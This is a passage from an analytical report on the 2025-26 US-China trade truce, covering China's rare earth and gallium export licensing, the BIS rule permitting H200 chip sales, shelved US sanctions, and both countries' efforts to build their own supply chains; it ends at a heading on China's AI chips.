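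It is harder to say how much of this China caused. Customs data reflect what buyers chose as well as what Beijing allowed, as Evenett cautions. American buyers had other reasons to buy less from China, including tariffs. Silverado found that they imported more magnets from Japan, Europe and Southeast Asia in the first half of 2026, but not enough to offset the fall in weight. The number of sintered magnets entering the United States had risen since 2024. Those from China were getting smaller, so a fall measured in tonnes may exaggerate the loss to manufacturers.

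Magnets also reach the United States inside other products, and the customs code for magnets does not cover these. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the United States imported 451,575 electric cars in 2025, more than half of them from Mexico, and that each motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets. At one motor per car, that is roughly 450 to 900 tonnes of magnets, or about one month's direct imports from China. Many of these magnets were probably Chinese, since Mexico and most of the other exporting countries make few of their own. This trade weakens the effect of any Chinese restriction on direct sales to Americans, but it also means that a cut-off aimed at Mexico or Germany would affect the United States.

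### Yttrium and the other licensed materials

The situation is much worse for the separated metals and compounds that need a licence under the April regime. US trade in these materials is mainly in yttrium, which engine makers use in coatings that keep jet turbines from melting. The United States imports all its yttrium.

China's yttrium exports to the United States fell 95 percent, from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls to 17 tonnes between April and December 2025, according to CSIS. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports a smaller fall for yttrium oxide, about 75 percent, because it compares all of 2025 with 2024 and so includes three months before the controls began.

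The truce did not end the shortage. Yttrium shipments reached 20 tonnes in February 2026, compared with more than 66 in January 2025. The June edition of Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) reported strong exports of yttrium and lutetium in March, a decline in April and none in May. Combined exports of all the licensed metals and compounds were 8 tonnes in June and 29 in July, and yttrium oxide accounted for almost all of the increase. Before April 2025, the monthly total had often exceeded 50 tonnes and sometimes 100. Silverado's *Rare Earth Trade Report* (2026) records another sizeable shipment of yttrium oxide ahead of the leaders' meeting in September, but a total for the year still far below normal.

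These movements do not match the diplomatic calendar well. Exports fell to zero in the month of the Beijing summit. Before the September summit, yttrium exports recovered while magnet exports declined. Evenett found that trade in rare earth metals is irregular even in ordinary times (one category had no exports in 23 of 62 months) and warned against headlines based on a single month.

The same caution applies to reports that the United States received "zero" of some element. Evenett writes that the United States had not received "a single kilogramme of yttrium" since Busan, but his metals data exclude oxides and compounds, the forms in which most yttrium is shipped. American factories bought only trace amounts of Chinese dysprosium and terbium before the controls because few of them made magnets, so a zero for those two metals is close to normal.

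CSIS reported that aerospace manufacturers were rationing yttrium and warning that they might have to stop making some products, so weak demand is not a plausible explanation in its case. This is the clearest evidence that China kept withholding a material that American industry badly wanted.

Gallium is a second case. China suspended its ban on sales to the United States but kept the 2023 licence requirement. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* found growing evidence that exports to the United States had not resumed in any meaningful way. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. Licensing restrictions, rather than a shortage of gallium, would explain this gap.

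### The 75 percent figure

In November 2026 Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS reported that US rare earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). They found that China's selective controls hit the United States and Japan hardest. The meaning of the 75 percent figure depends heavily on the months compared, the source of the data and the products covered, none of which Newsroom America's account gives.

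It cannot describe magnets, which are down by a fifth at most, and it is unlikely to describe all rare earths by weight. The United States buys more lanthanum from China than any other rare earth oxide. Oil refineries use it as a catalyst, and China has never put it under licence. CSIS's earlier report put US imports of rare earth compounds and metals at 18,100 tonnes in 2025. A loss of 50 or 100 tonnes a month would hardly show in that total.

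The figure does match the licensed metals and compounds. Silverado's numbers for May, June and July 2026 average about 12 tonnes a month, which is roughly 75 percent below 50 tonnes and 88 percent below 100. So Baskaran and Martin were probably measuring this group, or something close to it. If so, their finding is sound and important for jet engines and defence, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of magnet supplies to car factories.

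The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中 희토류 수출 조이자…美·日 '탈중국 공급망' 속도*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that exports of the seven licensed rare earths to the United States fell by just 14 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the first half of 2025. The controls had already depressed exports in the earlier period, when they were in force for almost half of the six months, so the 14 percent fall is compatible with a far larger fall from the 2024 level.

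Total Chinese rare earth exports are a poor measure of whether the truce was working, because they can hide a shortfall in heavy rare earths. Total exports rose 26.5 percent in November 2025, to 5,494 tonnes, according to *China’s rare earth exports jump in November after Xi-Trump meeting* (2025). Six months later, Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) found that exports of heavy rare earths were still down by half.

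### Punishment, industrial policy or security screening

Evenett suggests that the uneven supply "has the whiff of divide and rule". On this view, China rewards countries that stay out of its quarrel with Washington and reminds them what they could lose. The smaller American deliveries might be delayed punishment for the tariffs of 2025. South Korea, which received all 11 tonnes of dysprosium that China exported in July 2026, fits the pattern.

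China tightened its export controls on Japan in January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about intervening in a conflict over Taiwan. Exports of the seven licensed rare earths to Japan fell by 51 percent in the first half of the year, according to the Nikkei figures. But Evenett found that Japan's magnet imports were one and a half times their usual level through April, and saw no sign that China had cut off Japanese buyers. Both findings can be right, because Evenett did not count oxides and compounds. China was apparently restricting the materials that Japan's magnet makers need while selling Japan finished magnets.

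That combination also suits Chinese industry. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, argues that China's strategy is to support its manufacturers and encourage them to export, while using licences to keep full control and oversight of certain rare earths. A government with those aims would sell magnets freely and ration the oxides that foreign rivals could turn into magnets, even if it had no dispute with any country. This explains why magnet exports recovered and compound exports did not, but not why the United States did worse than Europe in both.

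China says it screens export applications for military use. MOFCOM's December statement promised approval for civilian applications, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent international instability. This explanation could be true for yttrium, which is used in high-powered lasers and in coatings for both military and civilian engines. Chinese officials could reject many American applications for it without breaking MOFCOM's promise. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary magnets, and it is impossible to check while MOFCOM decides what counts as civilian.

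All three motives probably play some part, and trade data cannot separate them. The data do show that the April regime was enough to keep one country short of particular materials for a year, while the October rules stayed suspended and total exports grew. In November 2025 FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) warned that Beijing was not giving up its most potent weapons, and this proved correct for yttrium and gallium.

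American officials had little ground for calling this a breach. China had suspended the measures named in its own notices, for the period they stated. The broader promise of general licences for all American users appeared in a White House fact sheet that China never adopted. In July 2026 Greer told the Senate that minerals were arriving, though "not at the pace we would want" (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). He described China's obligation as a commitment to speed up export applications, which is much less than the removal of controls that the White House had announced nine months earlier.

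## December 2025 to August 2026: H200 sales and delayed US controls

While MOFCOM was rationing yttrium, the United States relaxed one of the chip controls it had kept at Busan. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent payment to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Over the same winter his administration shelved a series of sanctions and technology restrictions that China would have resented, and the rare earth threat explains this much better than it explains the H200 decision.

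### What the January rule allowed

The H200 is from Hopper, Nvidia's chip generation before Blackwell. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800. Its TPP is also nearly seven times that of the H20, which the US government had let back into China the previous summer, though the two chips are much closer in memory.

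| | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| BIS limit for case-by-case review | Under 21,000 | None | Under 6,500 GB/s |

The step from the H20 to the H200 therefore did most for Chinese companies that train models, the H20's weak point.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. Sellers still needed a licence, but BIS no longer presumed it would refuse one for a chip under both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies, but Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

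The rule caps a company's exports of a chip to China at half of what it has shipped to US customers since the chip's launch, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. An older chip that sold well in the United States therefore has a bigger allowance than a new one. The seller must also show that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.

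Other conditions apply to the buyer, which cannot be a military user or on the Entity List, and cannot rent computing power to anyone who is. The seller must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote customers in China and several other countries, and describe how the buyer screens them. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, so the safeguard depends on how accurate the buyer's account is and how well BIS can check it.

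An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on US soil. The test can detect a chip that is more powerful than its seller declared, but it cannot detect later misuse by the buyer.

The government collects the 25 percent payment through a separate tariff on imported chips, not through the rule itself. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff, have them tested and then ship them to China. Because the payment is charged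 on imports, it also avoids, at least formally, the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had put the legality of the 15 percent deal of August 2025 in question.

BIS would review a Chinese company's application to use H200s in Shanghai case by case, but would still presume denial if the company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

### How few chips reached the mainland

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. On the day BIS posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported a complaint from Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting American strategy. Chinese buyers paused their orders on official guidance, according to the consultancy Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business*, and Nvidia had delivered nothing by the May summit. The United States had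 by then approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing eased its position slightly in the summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a July article in The Information that said Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

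American licences allowed far more than that. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the limit was understood to be 100,000 chips per company, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* added that most of the chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

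| Stage | Number of H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 100,000 per buyer, with ten buyers approved in May 2026 | James; AsiaOne |
| Imports Beijing was prepared to approve | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total | AsiaOne, citing The Information |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Received on the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies | AsiaOne |

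The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

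The $2.4 billion was also only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than Beijing let in, so the resistance to the H200 came from the government rather than from buyers. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

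### The measures Washington shelved

In early December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a long hacking campaign against telecoms companies. It also reported that there would be no major new export controls on China, according to the Standard's summary, *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. In January CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration had "effectively paused any new competitive actions toward China".

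In a February investigation, Reuters identified five more shelved measures (The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*). In June, it found that an interagency committee had in 2025 approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the Commerce Department had never published the names (Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026).

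| Measure | Reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security | Halted, December 2025 | The Standard, citing the Financial Times |
| Major new export controls on China | None to come, December 2025 | The Standard, citing the Financial Times |
| Import limits on Chinese drones | Withdrawn by January 2026 | CNAS |
| Ban on China Telecom's US operations | Shelved by February 2026 | The Standard, from Reuters |
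| Limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres | Shelved by February 2026 | The Standard, from Reuters |
| Ban on TP-Link routers | On hold, February 2026 | The Standard, from Reuters |
| Ban on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile | On hold, February 2026 | The Standard, from Reuters |
| Ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses | On hold, February 2026 | The Standard, from Reuters |
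| More than 100 Entity List additions | Approved but unpublished, June 2026 | Malay Mail, from Reuters |
| New global rule on AI chip exports, to replace the one of January 2025 | Unpublished, June 2026 | Malay Mail, from Reuters |

Most of the February items concern what Americans may buy from China, so they would not have changed China's access to chips. The unpublished listings would have, because at least 75 of the companies worked in advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models. Reuters' sources also said that in 2025 officials had identified dozens of companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them either.

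Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculated that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. By 26 June 2026, it had added none for eight months. They argue that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep changing names and setting up new intermediaries.

The frozen Entity List also weakened the H200 rule, whose conditions exclude listed companies. DeepSeek was not on the list, even though the committee had voted to add it, so the rule did not exclude it automatically. BIS could still have refused a licence for DeepSeek case by case.

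### The measures that went ahead

BIS kept enforcing its older rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two large cases. In February the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipping chipmaking equipment without licences. It had moved some assembly to South Korea to keep the business of a customer that BIS had listed. In June BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software covered by the foreign direct product rule.

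At the end of 2025, BIS removed three plants in China from a programme that lets approved buyers receive American goods without individual licences. In May 2026, it reminded exporters of the existing rule that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the companies operate.

In June the US government took one new step that China answered, adding more Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. On 22 June MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and cited the American additions as the reason, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). China also barred 46 American firms from its government procurement that day, according to Tao and Qi's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (2026).

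China's response was pointed, because two of its targets were trying to replace Chinese supply, but China did not bring back the October rules or cut off American buyers in general. Washington could therefore take at least some new action against Chinese companies without losing the truce. However, a list of military suppliers is a milder measure than a chip control, so it is hard to infer from this episode how China would have reacted to 100 new names on the Entity List.

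### What the Beijing summit settled

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and Jensen Huang joined the delegation at the last minute. Trade Representative Greer told Bloomberg that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" and that buying the H200 was a "sovereign decision" for China (Bloomberg Government, *Greer*, 2026). On the flight home, Trump told reporters that China had not approved the chip "because they chose not to, because they want to try and develop their own" (Hunnicutt, 2026).

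Reports disagree on whether Washington cleared the ten H200 buyers just before or just after the summit. The clearance did not lead to a Chinese commitment to buy. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI "guardrails", but did not elaborate.

The two governments' published accounts again differed on rare earths. Besides the promise about shortages of yttrium and other minerals, S&P Global reported, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about its restrictions on rare earth processing equipment and technology. The second promise could have mattered more in the long run because other countries need the equipment to build refineries. But MOFCOM's summary of the summit did not mention rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

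The firmest results concerned trade in general. The two governments set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs, and China agreed to resume some imports of American poultry. The White House also adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) cited this as a sign that Washington was reacting to Xi's framing. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* listed the extension of the truce and any guarantee of rare earth supplies as still pending. The paired suspensions were due to end in six months, and neither government had announced what would follow.

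### Congress pushes the other way

Members of both parties tried to limit the president's control over chip sales. The House bill introduced within hours of the Busan meeting would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Congress left that requirement out of its annual defence act in December 2025, although BIS put a weaker version into the H200 rule. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block advanced chip sales much as it can with arms sales.

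Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a bill before the Beijing summit to block exports of the H200 and other advanced chips, according to BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. None of these proposals had stopped the sales by October 2026, when Nvidia was still shipping H200s under licence.

The MATCH Act would tighten American controls on chipmaking tools and set a 150-day timetable for the Netherlands and Japan to align theirs. It was still a bill in May 2026, when MOFCOM publicly attacked it in the days before the summit, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. China campaigned against the bill while turning away chips that the United States had offered to sell, which fits McGuire's argument that tools are the stronger American chokepoint.

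Pressure in Congress kept growing through the autumn. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported in November that a senator had introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status.

### Why the line softened

If fear of another rare earth cut-off was the cause, the administration would be expected to have avoided anything likely to provoke China, including measures unrelated to chips. The shelved measures fit this well. Their targets were a spy agency, a router company and a maker of electric buses, which have little in common except that Beijing would have objected to action against them.

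There are also accounts from inside the government. The Financial Times' sources said the strategy was to keep relations stable until the United States could reduce its dependence, and Benzinga's *US Reportedly Pauses Salt-Typhoon Sanctions On China, Shelves New Export Controls* (2025) linked the decision to rare earths. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy trade representative, said that China's willingness to use its leverage "ties the president's hands".

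Other causes contributed to the pause. Kessler had moved slowly on several of the measures before the truce, and Miller & Chevalier mention staff turnover and the long government shutdown. But a shortage of staff explains little, because the committee had already approved the Entity List names and the Commerce Department only had to publish them. After the truce, officials also told the office that handles foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", which makes sense only if China was the reason for the pause.

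Trump's wish for summits is harder to separate from fear of a rare earth cut-off, because both were reasons for the same restraint. Three more meetings were planned or hoped for in 2026, so he would have had reason to hold back even if magnets had been plentiful. Still, the officials who explained the policy to reporters repeatedly cited rare earths.

The H200 decision fits the rare earth explanation badly. China had suspended the October rules a month before Trump's announcement, so Washington did not need a new concession to get that suspension. Relief on chipmaking tools would also have been a better concession, because China wanted it more, but Miller & Chevalier's review of BIS's actions to June 2026 includes an easing for chips and none for tools.

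There is some evidence that the H200 sales were part of a bargain over rare earths. AsiaOne's report on the November halt calls the H200 arrangement an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". A contributor to the Stanford University DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the chip easing and the rare earth suspension as two halves of the same de-escalation. Trump may well have meant the offer partly as a gesture of goodwill, and China could value a looser control in principle while discouraging the purchases. But Beijing refused most of the chips and American buyers still received fewer magnets than before, so if the United States offered the H200 in exchange for rare earths, it got very little in return.

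Nvidia's lobbying is the simplest explanation for why the administration offered a chip that Beijing did not want. Nvidia wanted to sell the H200, and Chinese companies wanted to buy it. Huang had pressed for the sales for months, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the arrangement as one that he and Trump brokered. Lobbying would also explain why the administration relaxed a control on Nvidia's products but left the tool controls in place.

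If lobbying was the cause, the policy should have become stricter once Huang lost his influence. He resigned in November 2026, and within days the administration moved to close loopholes in the chip controls, including with the remote access rule. The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but Huang left amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which gave the White House a separate reason to look tough. Lobbying also had limits while he was in charge, because Nvidia never got permission to sell Blackwells and had to accept the 25 percent charge.

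Another explanation is the doctrine that China should depend on American chips, which made Beijing's reluctance a reason to offer something better. In November 2025 Kress told investors that large orders from China had "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition, according to a transcript carried by Climateer Investing (2025). Less than three weeks later Trump offered a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Kessler also defended the rule on these grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

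But a government whose priority was keeping China dependent on American chips would not have capped sales to China at half the American total, or added a tariff that makes the H200 more expensive relative to Huawei's chips. Those terms look more like concessions to critics in the United States. Beijing also worked around the strategy by allowing some H200s for training and steering inference to Chinese processors. It could then use American chips where it most needed them while keeping a large market for its own manufacturers. The amounts were small, but this is close to the outcome that opponents of the sales had feared.

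The doctrine's influence is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because Huang was the doctrine's best-known advocate. The change in policy after his resignation is slight evidence for lobbying, since a strategy that officials believed in for its own sake should have survived one chief executive's departure.

Revenue is the weakest explanation. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which the federal government spends in under an hour. The payment does explain why the chips are routed through the United States, and it let Trump say the policy would "benefit American taxpayers" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). It probably made the decision easier to defend, but it was no reason to spare China Telecom or leave DeepSeek off a blacklist.

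Trump would probably have approved the H200 without the rare earth threat, since Huang had access to him and Trump had been open to selling China a better chip since August 2025. The threat may have helped by weakening the officials who would normally have objected, as it seems to have done with the H20. It seems much less likely that the Commerce Department would have delayed more than 100 approved listings for months if China had not been able to stop American assembly lines.

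## How each side used the truce to reduce its dependence

Officials told the Financial Times that the Trump administration was holding back new measures until the United States needed fewer Chinese minerals. China also had a year to replace American chips and tools. Whether the truce favoured either country depends on how quickly each can build its own supply, and public estimates of that range from ten months to beyond 2035.

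Trump gave the shortest timeline, telling reporters on 17 November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China's rare earth output within ten months, according to 观察者网's *特朗普声称：美稀土产量将在10个月内追平中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a CNN report. American mines produced about 50,000 tonnes in 2025 and Chinese mines 270,000. Even if American mining grew fivefold in that time, the country would still depend on China for most refining and nearly all magnets.

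### The MP Materials price floor

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed on a support package worth billions of dollars with MP Materials, which owns the only active rare earth mine in the United States. The package includes a ten-year price floor for the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth geology tilts global playing field toward China* (2026). Chinese producers are larger and have lower costs, so investors in a competitor have to worry that prices will collapse just as its new plant opens. If the market price falls below the floor, the government pays the difference.

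The government guarantees MP Materials a price floor of $110 a kilogram, according to The Markets Daily's investment newsletter *Trump's Next Ban*. In the quarter before the floor took effect on 1 October 2025, MP Materials (2025) reported an average selling price of $59 a kilogram and output of 721 tonnes. At that price and output, the guarantee would cost the government about $37 million a quarter, which is small compared with the cost of another magnet shortage. MP Materials also stopped selling to China.

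The guarantee does not cover the elements in shortest supply. According to Benchmark's *Ex-China rare earths premium to grow, especially for heavies*, the American price floors for MP Materials and the Australian producer Lynas apply only to neodymium and praseodymium, which China's export restrictions affect less.

### Light rare earths and magnets

Lynas was producing nearly 2,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a quarter in early 2026, according to Quartr's *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. Adding MP Materials' output in late 2025 gives a combined annual rate of about 11,000 tonnes. Magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earths by weight, so this could supply about 30,000 tonnes of magnets before manufacturing losses.

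The consultancy Arthur D. Little estimated that the US needed about 48,000 tonnes of the most common type of rare earth magnet in 2025 and produced about 300, according to a July 2026 Reuters report carried by 观察者网. American companies expected to have 5,000 tonnes of annual capacity by the end of 2026. MP Materials had built a magnet plant in Texas and hoped that General Motors would approve some of its magnets by then. Its second plant, for the Pentagon, is due to open in 2028, and the company plans to make 10,000 tonnes a year in total.

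The 48,000 tonnes of magnets that Americans use must include those inside imported cars, appliances and other goods, because China ships only about 6,000 tonnes a year directly to the United States. New capacity of 5,000 tonnes would cover about a tenth of that total use, but most of what American factories buy directly from Chinese magnet makers. If the plants run well, they could replace much of that direct trade within a few years, though the United States would still import Chinese magnets inside finished goods.

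A Reuters analysis of IEA data, reposted in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025), is much more optimistic, finding that the United States could meet about 95 percent of its own demand for magnet rare earths by 2030 if every planned project opens on time. The forecast is believable for light rare earths, but it probably measures refined material, not finished magnets. It also combines four elements, of which neodymium and praseodymium are by far the largest by weight.

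Global forecasts are more cautious. The same analysis projects that China will hold about 60 percent of magnet rare earth supply in 2030. *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's share of the neodymium-praseodymium market to fall by 21 percentage points by then. The Northern Miner's *Rare earth supply crunch triggers global power shift* puts the remaining share at 69 percent.

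The IEA expects rare earth demand outside China to be 50 percent higher in 2035 than today. Existing operations and their planned expansions would then meet about half of that demand in mining, a quarter in refining and well under a fifth in magnets. New projects would help, but far more companies want to open mines than magnet plants. Filling all the gaps would take about $60 billion over ten years.

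Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, though the IEA warns that actual spending is well behind. Refineries outside China cost 20 to 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run than those in China. Some of the equipment takes years to arrive, and China makes much of it. MOFCOM's June 2026 ban on dual-use exports to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth may therefore slow two of the companies that Washington was relying on most. By July the two companies were also in a legal dispute with each other (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Companies at core of US push to break China's rare-earth grip*).

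### Dysprosium and terbium

Chinese supply is slowest to replace for the heavy rare earths. China made 99 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium oxide in 2025, according to the consultancy Benchmark. It expected the West to rely on China for 91 percent of its heavy rare earths in 2030, down from 99 percent in 2024, as reported in *West scrambles to fill heavy rare earth gap as China rivalry deepens* (Onstad, Burton and Scheyder, 2025).

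| Project | Product | Annual capacity | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | About 36 tonnes at the rate of July–September 2025; 300 planned | May 2025; no date for the expansion | Argus (2025); Onstad and colleagues |
| MP Materials, California | Dysprosium and terbium | 200 tonnes | Commissioning planned from mid-2026 | MP Materials |
| Iluka, Australia | All heavy rare earths | Up to 750 tonnes | 2027 | Onstad and colleagues |

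Adamas Intelligence expects magnet plants outside China and Japan to have a capacity of 70,000 tonnes a year by 2030. They would need 1,650 tonnes of dysprosium oxide. The three projects above would produce a total of 1,250 tonnes at full capacity, even if all of Iluka's output is counted as dysprosium and terbium.

Refineries also need suitable ore, which MP Materials lacks. Its new plant can process 3,000 tonnes of feed a year, but in late 2025 the company had stockpiled only several hundred tonnes of concentrate. That concentrate is about 4 percent dysprosium and terbium, so even a full year's feed of the same quality would yield at most 120 tonnes of the two metals, well short of the plant's capacity of 200. MP Materials is therefore looking for other suppliers and plans to recycle magnets from Apple. Iluka has arranged to buy ore from a mine that is due to open in 2028.

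The consultancy CRU expects mines outside China to supply only 29 percent of the heavy rare earths that car and wind turbine makers outside China will use in 2035. Manufacturers can make magnets without heavy rare earths, but those magnets lose strength in motors that run fast and hot, such as the ones in electric cars.

American and European buyers may become worse off over the next year or so. In 2025 dysprosium oxide cost 4.4 times as much in North America as in China, and Benchmark forecasts a ratio of 8.3 by 2027. Japan has been diversifying since 2010, but its manufacturers were still getting only about two-thirds of the rare earth material they needed in the first half of 2026, according to an Argus analysis cited by Shine in the trade magazine Skillings, which expects the shortage to last until at least 2027.

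The strongest argument for faster progress is that these markets are tiny. An analyst at S&P Global said that opening two or three mines would be enough to shift the balance for some elements. That is plausible for a single element, and it explains why government money could have an unusually large effect. But according to the same report, the one Brazilian mine already working on heavy rare earths is not expected to finish ramping up until the end of 2027.

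### Weapons makers, stockpiles and agreements

Weapons makers may end their dependence on China sooner than carmakers because they need much less rare earth material. The American defence industry uses 50 to 100 tonnes of samarium a year, mostly in magnets for missiles and aircraft, according to the refining company Phoenix Tailings. *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company could make about 200 kilograms of the metal a year and aimed for 120 tonnes in 2027 or 2028. A $500 million Pentagon loan is paying for a new factory, which will take 14 to 18 months to build.

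Defence buyers can also afford European prices. Arnold Magnetic Technologies, a New York company that makes samarium magnets for Tomahawk missiles, now buys from the Belgian firm Solvay. Solvay began separating samarium, dysprosium and terbium in France in 2026. Lynas also started producing samarium oxide that year, as Resources Review's *Lynas achieves early samarium oxide production milestone* reported.

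From 1 January 2027, nine days before China's suspension of the October rules runs out, the Pentagon will bar American defence contractors from buying rare earths, magnets, tungsten and certain other metals from China. Trump signed an order on 20 July 2026 that made exemptions harder to get. The mining analyst Chris Berry told Reuters that it was almost impossible to produce enough by January to make exemptions unnecessary. Phoenix Tailings' chief executive complained that contractors would keep buying Chinese material for as long as the government allowed it. Both may be right, because suppliers need orders to finance new plants and contractors cannot place those orders until the plants exist.

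A stockpile would be quicker. The IEA estimates that a one-year stockpile of exposed magnet materials for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. Yet the US government held no stockpile of heavy rare earths in early 2026, according to Johnston. In February the administration launched Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals for American manufacturers. In April officials acknowledged that it would at first buy partly from China, 观察者网 reported. MOFCOM's general licences set a volume for each customer, so the ministry has some control over how fast the reserve can add licensed rare earths.

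The mineral agreements the United States has signed since 2025 have a less immediate effect. Australia signed one in October 2025, days before Malaysia, Thailand and Japan. The Malaysian agreement could matter sooner than the others because Lynas refines its heavy rare earths in Malaysia, which promised not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the United States. Purchase contracts are better evidence of future supply than statements of cooperation. Lynas has signed a 12-year supply agreement with Japan and a binding letter of intent with the US government, according to Quartr. Japan and the United States are therefore competing for the same small output of dysprosium and terbium.

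### China's AI chips

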